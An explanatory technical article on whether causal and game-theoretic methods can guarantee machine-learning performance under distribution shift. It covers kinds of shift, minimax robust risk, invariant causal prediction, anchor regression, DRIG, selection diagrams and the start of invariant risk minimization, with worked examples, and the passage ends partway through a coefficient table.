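# Can causal and game-theoretic methods guarantee that machine learning works under distribution shift?

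## What is distribution shift, and what would a guarantee against it say?

Machine learning builds predictors from examples. A hospital might take past chest X-rays and the diagnoses physicians made from them, and fit a function that predicts a diagnosis from a new X-ray. The function's inputs are called features, written $X$, and the quantity it predicts is called the target or label, written $Y$. The standard theory of why this works assumes that the training examples and later cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the predictor is used on.

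Such differences are common and often reduce accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% lost accuracy on external datasets. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in area under the curve, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Two bodies of theory offer protection. Causal methods rely on mechanisms that stay fixed when conditions change, and game-theoretic methods train a predictor against the worst conditions an imagined opponent could choose.

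An environment, or domain, is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as one hospital or one state, and it has its own probability distribution. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a given distribution, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between prediction and truth. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that, for independent draws from a single distribution, some learning algorithms provably converge to the lowest achievable risk as data accumulate. Once conditions change, that guarantee no longer applies, and the predictions can become arbitrarily bad.

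### Kinds of shift

Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ changes.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Inputs can also change for clerical reasons. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team monitoring it saw troponin blood tests gradually dwindle among its inputs because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that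 did not occur in the training data.

In a label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but many more patients have it.

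The third kind, concept shift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, American states set different eligibility rules for food stamps, so households with identical attributes can receive them in one state but not in another. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its running example.

These categories overlap. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else. If the prevalence of pneumonia is 0.1% in August, a patient with the sign has pneumonia with probability 0.8%. If the prevalence is 5% in January, the probability is about 30%. So a pure label shift also changes the relation between features and label, and a predictor trained on August data will underestimate the risk of pneumonia in January.

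The type of shift also depends on which features were recorded. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a COVID-19 model that learned to predict death from pre-vaccination patients and would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. This is a change in the relation between features and death if vaccination status is missing from the features, and a change in the features if it is included, although the training data still contain no vaccinated patients to learn from. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), most shifts in image data are covariate shifts, since people label pictures consistently, while in tables of personal or economic data the relation itself often shifts because important variables are missing.

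### The parts of a guarantee

A promise that a predictor "works under distribution shift" has no content until someone lists the shifts. The robustness set, written $\mathcal{P}$, is the set of test distributions against which a guarantee is meant to hold. Writing $R(f; P)$ for the risk of predictor $f$ under distribution $P$, the robust risk of $f$ is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(f; P),$$

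where the supremum, $\sup$, is in effect the highest value that the risk reaches anywhere in the set.

A guarantee has three parts: a set of allowed shifts $\mathcal{P}$, a predictor $f$, and a bound $b$ such that $R_{\text{rob}}(f) \le b$. The classical theorem about ordinary training fits this form. The set contains only the training distribution, the predictor is the output of the training algorithm, and the bound is the lowest achievable risk plus an error term that shrinks as the sample grows.

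Adding distributions to $\mathcal{P}$ can raise the robust risk of a fixed predictor but never lower it, so a guarantee that covers more distributions generally has a weaker bound. For this reason, *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) treats the choice of $\mathcal{P}$ as central to the framework. Many theorems in the field also don't give a value for $b$. They prove that $f$ has the smallest robust risk of any predictor in some class, but that risk may still be too high for the intended use, such as diagnosing patients in a clinic.

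### Why some shifts have to be off limits

If $\mathcal{P}$ contained every distribution, every deterministic yes-or-no classifier would have a robust risk of 1, however it was trained. For any such classifier, there is a distribution on which the true label is always the opposite of its output, so it errs on every case. Tossing a coin would be better, with an expected error of one half.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that assuming the labels follow a fixed rule from a short list is not enough for a guarantee. Take three different yes-or-no rules over an infinite set of inputs. At least two of the rules agree on each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no number of examples can show which of the two rules is correct, so the learner may choose the wrong one. The theorem uses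 a severe standard because it requires the learner to recover the rule exactly, but the paper adds that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the inputs the learner trains on to the inputs where it will have to perform.

The hard part is finding an assumption of the right strength. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an assumption that is too strong will not hold in real problems, and one that is too weak will have no useful consequences.

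### The learner and the opponent

Given a robustness set, the natural aim is the predictor with the smallest robust risk:

$$\min_{f} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(f; P).$$

This is the minimax view. It describes a game in which a learner picks a predictor, and an opponent who sees the choice then picks the test distribution from $\mathcal{P}$ on which that predictor does worst. The order of moves matters because a learner who knew the test distribution in advance could tailor the predictor to it.

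The opponent is imaginary, and assuming one is pessimistic. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang note in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) that anyone with a probability model of future environments could aim for good performance in a typical one. Optimizing for the worst case is reasonable when no such model exists or when a single bad failure would be intolerable.

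Methods differ mostly in how they choose $\mathcal{P}$. If it contains only the training distribution, the game reduces to ERM. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to build a larger set. The first is to use a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. A ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also contain shifts that could never occur, and protecting against those worsens the predictor's performance elsewhere. A smaller ball may leave out shifts that do occur. The second way is to build the set from groups that the designer defines beforehand, as group DRO does. The third is to derive the set from a causal model.

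### Shifts as interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The equations work like assignments in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A robustness set can then consist of all the distributions that some class of interventions produces.

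Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

$N(0,v)$ stands for independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. The feature $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ is an effect of it. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, a least-squares fit on both features gives roughly $\hat{Y} = 0.09\,X_1 + 0.91\,X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.91, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which uses only the cause, has an error of 10. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on the effect, which improves predictions as long as nothing changes.

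Now suppose someone intervenes and fixes $X_2$ at one million. The target does not change, because $X_2$ does not appear in its equation, but the fitted rule predicts about 909,000. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ still has an error of 10. It is a causal predictor, one that uses only features believed to be causes of the target. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) explain in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that interventions on variables other than $Y$ leave the distribution of $Y$ given its causes unchanged. Proofs that causal predictors are optimal in the worst case start from this principle. They also observe that the causal model only has to reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions for this purpose, even if it gets other causal questions wrong.

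Hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that influence both the features and the target, complicate this. The predictor's only input is $X$. In the framework of Christiansen and colleagues, an intervention on $X$ preserves the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ and the confounder, but it may change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ alone. The confounder can also shift, and then the features, the labels and the relation between them may all change at once. Reddy and colleagues simulated environments that differed in the average value of a hidden confounder. Within each environment $Y$ rose with $X$, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope.

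### Non-causal and spurious

Not every feature outside the causes of the target is a liability, though the term "spurious correlation" can suggest otherwise. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that in statistics the term covers any non-causal correlation, whether it arises by chance or from a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely, and Bell and Wang found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. For robustness, the useful definition is an association between a feature and the target that holds in the training data but changes in other environments.

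On that definition, a non-causal association need not be spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which don't affect each other but both depend on the phase of the moon. Someone who predicts the tide from the moonlight will do reasonably well as long as the moon's cycle stays the same. They also cite a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in three American hospitals, where the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. Technicians in different hospitals put the token in slightly different places. Its association with pneumonia is also non-causal, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in a new hospital.

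*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the distribution of the target given that feature is the same in every environment. This definition refers only to probabilities, so a feature can be a cause of the target and still be unstable. For example, household income helps determine who receives food stamps, but the relation between them varies by state because states have different rules. A causal predictor is therefore safe only against shifts that don't change the equation relating the target to its causes.

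### Cows and camels

The most popular example in the field is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) studied animal recognition in images from twenty camera traps and found that classifiers did poorly at locations absent from the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this finding into a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape.

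In an example from *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the background colour indicates the right animal in 95% of pictures from one training environment and 70% from a second. Suppose also that body shape, as far as the classifier can make it out, indicates the right animal in 80% of pictures from both environments, and that each environment contributes the same number of pictures.

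| Environment | Background right | Body shape right |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 95% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Both, pooled | 82.5% | 80% |
| Test A | 10% | 80% |
| Test B | 90% | 80% |

ERM uses only the pooled data, where the background is the more accurate feature. Combining it with the shape does not improve accuracy. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the two features err independently within each environment. When the features agree, the best rule follows them. They disagree with the background correct in 16.5% of all pictures (0.825 × 0.20) and with the shape correct in 14% (0.175 × 0.80), so the best rule for the pooled data always follows the background.

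In test environment A, where most of the cows are on sand, the background rule is right for 10% of pictures, while the body-shape rule is right for 80%. In test environment B, the background rule is right for 90%, so a cautious learner who ignored the background is ten percentage points less accurate. The two rules are equally accurate when the background rule is right for 80% of pictures.

Even with the same training data, which predictor is robust depends on the robustness set. If the set contains environments where the background is right for anywhere from 0% to 100% of pictures, and the shape is right for 80% in every environment, the background rule has a robust risk of 1 and the shape rule has one of 0.2. A minimax learner therefore picks the shape rule. If the set is limited to environments where the background is right for at least 85% of pictures, the background rule's robust risk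 drops to 0.15, and it becomes the better choice.

The full guarantee for the shape rule is that it errs on at most 20% of pictures in every environment where body shape is right for at least 80% of them, whatever the background. Body shape was right for 80% of pictures in both training environments, which is some evidence that the figure will hold elsewhere but does not prove it. In a third environment with foggy photographs, body shape could be right for fewer than 80%.

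## When does a causal model guarantee performance under shift?

A causal equation still holds after interventions on the other variables, a principle that *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) traces to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The central theorem of causal robustness adds that if the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no predictor has a lower robust risk than the one built on the target's direct causes. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states the theorem for linear models and credits it to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

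Let $X_S$ stand for the direct causes of $Y$, and suppose that

$$Y \leftarrow g(X_S, \varepsilon),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_S$. Let the robustness set $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution that interventions on the features can produce, however many there are and however strong, as long as the equation for $Y$ stays as it is. Under squared loss, the causal predictor $f_c(x) = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ then satisfies

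$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(f_c; P) \;\le\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(f; P) \quad \text{for every predictor } f.$$

A model with two features makes this concrete:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_2 + a.$$

Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and $a$ is a shift that differs between environments. The causal predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has expected squared error 1, the variance of the noise in $Y$, for every value of $a$. A linear predictor that gives $X_2$ nonzero weight has unbounded error, because the opponent can make $a$ arbitrarily large.

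The general proof rests on a move that is always open to the opponent. Take any predictor $f$ and any distribution $Q$ in the set. The opponent can build a new distribution $P$ by giving the causes the same joint distribution as under $Q$ and replacing every other feature with random noise unrelated to anything else. This takes only interventions on features, so $P$ is in the set too. Under $P$ the non-causal features are useless, and the best prediction from all the features is the average of $Y$ given its causes, which is $f_c$. Hence $R(f; P) \ge R(f_c; P)$. But $f_c$ depends only on the causes, and the causes and the target have the same joint distribution under $P$ and $Q$, so $R(f_c; P) = R(f_c; Q)$. Together these give

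$$R(f; P) \ge R(f_c; Q).$$

For every distribution on which the causal predictor does badly, there is one on which $f$ does at least as badly. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses the same construction for a wider class of predictors.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses six assumptions:

- The features include every direct cause of the target. An unobserved cause is harmless only if it is independent of the observed ones and its own distribution never changes.
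- No intervention touches the equation for $Y$, including the distribution of its noise.
- The target does not feed back into its own causes.
- The opponent can intervene on all the non-causal features, strongly enough to destroy the information in them. Without this, the causal predictor is still stable, but another predictor may be better.
- The learner knows which features are the causes, and knows the average of $Y$ at every value the causes might take. A large intervention can push a cause outside the range of the training data, where only a further assumption such as linearity fixes the answer.
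- The loss is squared error, for which the conditional mean is the best prediction. Other losses need a different summary of the same conditional distribution, such as the median for absolute error.

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. In an experiment that deletes one gene at a time, biologists know whether they deleted the target gene, so they can rule out interventions on $Y$. Hidden confounders are harder to exclude. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use an example in which a hidden variable $H$ influences both the feature and the target:

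$$X \leftarrow Z + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The direct effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 5/3 because $H$ raises both variables. So regressing $Y$ on its only observed cause does not recover the causal coefficient.

Knowing the true coefficient would not always help either. If only $X$ shifts, the causal rule $\hat{Y} = X$ has a constant error of 5. But if $H$ shifts by $t$, with $Z$ set to zero, the causal rule's error is $5 + 4t^2$, while the least-squares rule's is about $3.2 + 1.8t^2$, which is lower for every $t$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same ordering when they compared the two rules under shifts in a hidden confounder.

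### Finding the causes by looking for invariance

The theorem is of little use to someone who doesn't know the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find them from data collected in several environments. Given all its direct causes, the target has the same distribution in every environment, so a set of features whose relation to the target changes cannot be the complete set of causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

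1. For each subset of the features, test the hypothesis that the target has the same relation to that subset in every environment. In the linear version, this means equal regression coefficients and equally distributed residuals.
2. Keep every subset for which the test does not reject the hypothesis.
3. Report the features that belong to all the kept subsets.

If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the reported set $\hat{S}$ satisfies

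$$\Pr(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $S^*$ is the true set of causes. The proof takes two lines. The hypothesis is true for $S^*$, so the test keeps $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$. As *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) points out, the test only has to behave well on the true set, so there is no need to correct for the number of subsets.

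The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments or by how much. The analyst can even divide the data into environments arbitrarily, as long as the division does not depend on the target, its effects or a hidden confounder.

The guarantee limits false discoveries but does not ensure any true ones, and ICP often returns the empty set. The two-feature model shows how this happens, and the table gives the outcome with plenty of data from two environments.

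| Subset tested | Only $X_2$ shifts | $X_1$ and $X_2$ both shift |
|---|---|---|
| No features | Kept | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | Kept | Kept |
| $X_2$ | Rejected | Rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Rejected | Rejected |
| Reported causes | None | $X_1$ |

When only $X_2$ shifts, the distribution of $Y$ is the same in both environments. The empty feature set is therefore invariant, so ICP, which returns the intersection of all invariant sets, returns no features. It correctly rejects the misleading feature, but it cannot confirm the real cause because that cause did not shift.

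The method can also return an empty result for other reasons. With a single environment, every subset trivially passes the test, so the method makes no claim. If one feature nearly duplicates a cause, the test may keep one subset with the cause and another with the duplicate, and the two may share no features. With small samples, the test rejects too few subsets. If the model is wrong, for example because the true relation is curved, the test may reject every subset. Peters and colleagues regard the empty result in that case as a safe failure.

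The guarantee that ICP finds all the causes in a linear Gaussian model assumes much richer data, such as a separate intervention on every feature or a second environment in which the noise in all the features changes at once. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, identify two obstacles to large applications: ICP misses causes when the shifts affect only a few variables, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features. Their alternative also uses the fact that, among predictors that use no direct or indirect effects of the target, the one built on the direct causes has the smallest error.

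The error guarantee has held up well. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 settings, and ICP stayed within its 5% limit on false causes, while the error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more. But because ICP is cautious, it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, against 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise. In yeast data covering 6,170 genes, ICP predicted only eight cause-and-effect pairs that gene-deletion experiments could check. Six were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

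A third application used 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils to look for causes of completing a college degree. The two environments were pupils who lived less than ten miles from a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. The test kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes. Only the pupil's achievement test score and whether the father had a college degree had effects that stayed away from zero across all the subsets kept.

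If ICP returns no causes, the corresponding predictor is a constant. If it returns only some of them, the missing causes become part of the noise term. Their distribution can shift, so the theorem no longer applies.

### The price of unlimited protection

Even when all the causes are known, the causal predictor may not be the best choice. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, and that protecting against very large shifts makes a predictor less accurate under small ones.

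In the two-feature model, consider predictors of the form $(1-w)X_1 + wX_2$. The weights add up to 1 so that a shift in $X_1$ does no harm. Substituting the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$, the prediction error is $(1-w)\varepsilon_Y - w\varepsilon_2 - wa$, and its expected square is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + w^2a^2.$$

Ordinary regression on unshifted data picks $w = 1/2$, which averages the two noise terms and has an error of $0.5 + 0.25a^2$. The causal predictor has $w = 0$ and an error of 1. So the causal predictor is better only if $a^2$ exceeds 2, meaning the shift is more than about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise.

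Now suppose that the learner knows that $a^2$ is at most some bound $A$, but not the sign of $a$, so it cannot correct the prediction by adding a constant. The worst case is $a^2 = A$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2+A}, \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \frac{1+A}{2+A}.$$

With $A = 0$ this is ordinary regression, and as $A$ grows it approaches the causal predictor. With $A = 2$ the best weight is 1/4 and the worst-case error is 0.75, while ordinary regression and the causal predictor both have a worst-case error of 1.

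| Predictor | Error at $a^2=0$ | $a^2=2$ | $a^2=6$ | $a^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, $w=1/2$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| Best for $a^2 \le 2$, $w=1/4$ | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Causal, $w=0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compromise remains at least as good as the causal predictor up to $a^2 = 6$, well past the bound the learner planned for. When $a^2$ is above 6, the compromise is worse, and its error can grow without limit.

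### Anchor regression and DRIG

In the example, the learner could read off the best weight because it knew the equations and the bound. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds such a compromise from data. It requires an anchor, which is a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the label of the environment. Write $r$ for the prediction error on a case and $\bar{r}_e$ for the average error in its environment. With environment labels as the anchor, the method chooses the linear predictor that minimizes

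$$E\big[(r - \bar{r}_e)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[\bar{r}_e^{\,2}\big].$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within environments. The second measures the size of the average error in each environment, weighted by $\gamma$, which the user chooses. With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error on the pooled data.

Suppose half the training data for the two-feature model come from an environment with $a = 1$ and half from one with $a = -1$. The average error in each environment is $-wa$, so the objective becomes $(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2$, which equals the worst-case error for shifts with $a^2 \le \gamma$. Pooled regression gives $X_2$ a weight of 1/3, which is already less than the 1/2 from unshifted data. Setting $\gamma = 2$ gives the weight of 1/4 from the table, and very large values of $\gamma$ bring the weight close to zero.

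Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this equality holds generally for linear models with additive shifts. For any choice of coefficients, the objective equals the highest squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong. Minimizing the objective therefore minimizes the robust risk over those shifts.

The anchor may act directly on the target or on hidden confounders. The guarantee then also covers shifts of those kinds, which the causal theorem excludes, but the causal coefficients may no longer be identifiable. Anchor regression can also help when the coefficients are identifiable. In the example with the hidden variable $H$, when $X$ shifts by 1.8, the squared error is 5.0 for the causal rule, 4.7 for least squares and 4.3 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$.

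Anchor regression uses only differences in averages between environments. Suppose instead that there are two equally common training environments. In one, $a = 0$, and in the other, $a$ is $+2$ or $-2$ at random for each case. The average shift is zero in both, so the penalty has no effect, and the method returns the pooled regression, with $w = 1/4$, for any positive $\gamma$.

Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), the method that *Causality-oriented robustness* proposes, also uses changes in variance. Let $R_0$ be the risk in a reference environment with the smallest disturbances, $R_e$ the risk in environment $e$, and $\omega_e$ the weight of that environment. DRIG minimizes

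$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big)$$

over the coefficients $b$. In the last example, the excess risk of the second environment is $4w^2$, and half of that is $2w^2$. With $\gamma = 5$ the objective is $(1-w)^2 + w^2 + 10w^2$, so DRIG picks $w = 1/12$ and protects against shifts with a mean square of up to 10.

The general theorem has the same form. Collect the disturbances to all the variables in a vector $v$, and let $S^e$ be the matrix of their average products in environment $e$. DRIG has the smallest robust risk of any linear predictor over all disturbances that satisfy

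$$E[vv^\top] \preceq S^0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S^e - S^0),$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side is at least as large as the left in every direction. The disturbances may affect the features, the target and hidden confounders, as long as the linear relations among the observed variables stay fixed. When all the shifts are in averages, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. When the variances shift as well, DRIG protects against more directions. With only two environments, anchor regression can cover at most a two-dimensional space of disturbances, while DRIG can cover every direction if the second environment disturbs all the variables.

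As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients only if the training environments disturb the features in enough ways and leave the target and the hidden variables alone. DRIG's robustness guarantee does not need those conditions. *Causality-oriented robustness* gives an example in which every variable, including the target, is disturbed. In that example, the causal predictor's error grows with the size of the test shift, and DRIG with $\gamma = 5$ does much better.

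Neither method can predict how large future shifts will be. Someone has to choose $\gamma$ from knowledge of the field or from a sample of the test environment, and the two-feature table shows the harm of guessing too low. The directions of the shifts also matter. Kostin and colleagues show that when test shifts also occur in directions absent from training, DRIG is optimal only if those new shifts are infinitesimally small.

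### Selection diagrams and the surgery estimator

Anchor regression and DRIG use the training environments to determine which shifts to guard against. Someone who understands the system can instead specify which parts may change. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams for this purpose in 2011. A selection diagram is a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, plus a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ arbitrarily between environments. A predictor is stable if the probabilities it uses do not depend on the square nodes.

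Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the data, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are the same at every hospital, but prescribing policy varies, so the square node points to aspirin.

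Dropping features does not solve this problem. Taking aspirin is evidence of smoking, and therefore of cancer, but the strength of that evidence depends on the local policy. A model that uses only chest pain is also unstable, because aspirin affects pain. The only stable subset of features is the empty one, and a model with no features assigns every patient the same probability of cancer.

The surgery estimator keeps the features and removes the unstable relation between them. It predicts as if someone had assigned aspirin to patients without regard to smoking, an intervention written $do(A)$. For cancer $T$, chest pain $C$ and aspirin $A$, this gives

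$$P(T \mid C, do(A)) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A).$$

Both factors on the right are the same in every hospital, and the training data determine them.

Suppose 10% of all patients have lung cancer, and that among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the surgery estimator gives $0.06/(0.06 + 0.09)$, or 40%. Suppose also that the training hospital gives aspirin mainly to smokers, so that 20% of its aspirin users have cancer. An ordinary model trained there would predict $0.12/(0.12 + 0.08)$, or 60%, which is correct for that hospital. In a hospital that gives aspirin to everyone, the correct figure is 40%, so the ordinary model is 20 percentage points too high. The surgery estimator is correct there, but 20 points too low in the training hospital.

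Hidden variables can make it impossible to compute such an interventional distribution from the training data. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore searches through sets of inputs, discards those for which the distribution is not identifiable, and returns the predictor with the lowest error on held-out training data. They prove that any predictor it returns is stable, and that if it finds none, no stable predictor of this kind exists. The algorithm succeeds in every problem where some subset of features is stable, and in some problems where no subset is.

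The estimator can handle even a change in the target's mechanism, although the causal theorem requires that mechanism to stay fixed. If the effect of smoking on cancer varies between hospitals, the factor $P(C \mid T, A)$ is still stable, and the estimator can predict from that factor alone. In simulations of this case, ordinary regression had lower error close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away, while the estimator's error stayed flat.

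A stable estimator does not always have the smallest robust risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery estimator does if it equals an ordinary prediction from a subset of the features, or if it does not depend on the variables with unstable mechanisms. The two-feature model satisfies both conditions. The square node points to $X_2$, and intervening on $X_2$ cuts the link between $X_2$ and $Y$, which leaves the causal predictor. The aspirin example satisfies neither condition, so the theorem guarantees only that the estimator is the best among stable ones.

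### Removing only what is unstable

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) mark individual arrows in a causal graph as unstable and rank methods by how precisely they can remove those arrows. Choosing a subset of features is the least precise, because it often discards stable information along with the unstable. Interventions are more precise, but intervening on a variable cuts all the arrows that point to it, including stable and useful ones. Counterfactuals, which describe the value a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different, can remove a single arrow.

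For example, suppose the target influences both $X$ and $Z$, $X$ also influences $Z$, and the target's effect on $X$ is unstable. If each unit of $X$ raises $Z$ by $\lambda$, then $Z - \lambda X$ is the value $Z would have had with $X$ at zero. This quantity has a stable relation to the target, although $X$ and $Z$ do not. Using such counterfactuals requires more knowledge, because training data may not identify the effects involved, and we must also make assumptions about the form of the equations, such as the linearity used here.

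Removing an unstable relation increases average error if future shifts are mild. In one simulation, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria drew the strength of an unstable arrow from a normal distribution centred on its training value. The unstable predictor did better on average than the stable one until the standard deviation reached about 3.1, but its worst-case performance was worse at every standard deviation they tried. The two-feature model shows the same pattern. If $a$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$ across future environments, ordinary regression has an average error of $0.5 + 0.25s^2$ and beats the causal predictor on average whenever $s^2$ is below 2.

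Sometimes the remedy is to add a variable. The same paper discusses a hospital model which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would therefore have been dangerous. The unstable arrow runs from asthma to intensive care. If the data had recorded who received intensive care, a model that included this as an input would have been stable.

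In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) study a case where the right inputs include both a cause and an effect of the target. The task is to diagnose a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Body mass index influences both the disease and the recording. If only the distribution of body mass index shifts, the probability of disease given both the recording and the index stays the same, but the probability given the recording alone generally changes. In one simulation, a binary covariate stood in for a high index, and 40% of the training population had it. A predictor that ignored the covariate did worse than random guessing once that share rose above 80%. In another simulation, ignoring it made almost no difference.

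The advice reverses if the covariate and the disease are associated only through an unobserved third factor. When that association shifts, a predictor that includes the covariate can be less robust than one that omits it. Data from a single hospital cannot show which graph is correct, because both can produce the same joint distribution of covariate, disease and recording.

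## Can stable features be learned from data without knowing the causal graph?

The methods so far work on variables that someone has already named, such as aspirin use or chest pain. A photograph consists of pixels, and no subset of pixels is the cause of the label "cow". Any feature that is stable across environments, such as the animal's shape, is a combination of pixels that the learner has to construct. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is designed to learn such features without a causal graph, using training data labeled by environment.

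IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The result is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is the best possible one on top of $\Phi$ in every environment considered. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this means that the average of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ does not vary between environments. Among the invariant predictors, IRM selects the most accurate:

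$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimization problem.

Take the three-variable example from the first section, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and suppose that the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another. Least squares then gives these coefficients:

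| Features used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

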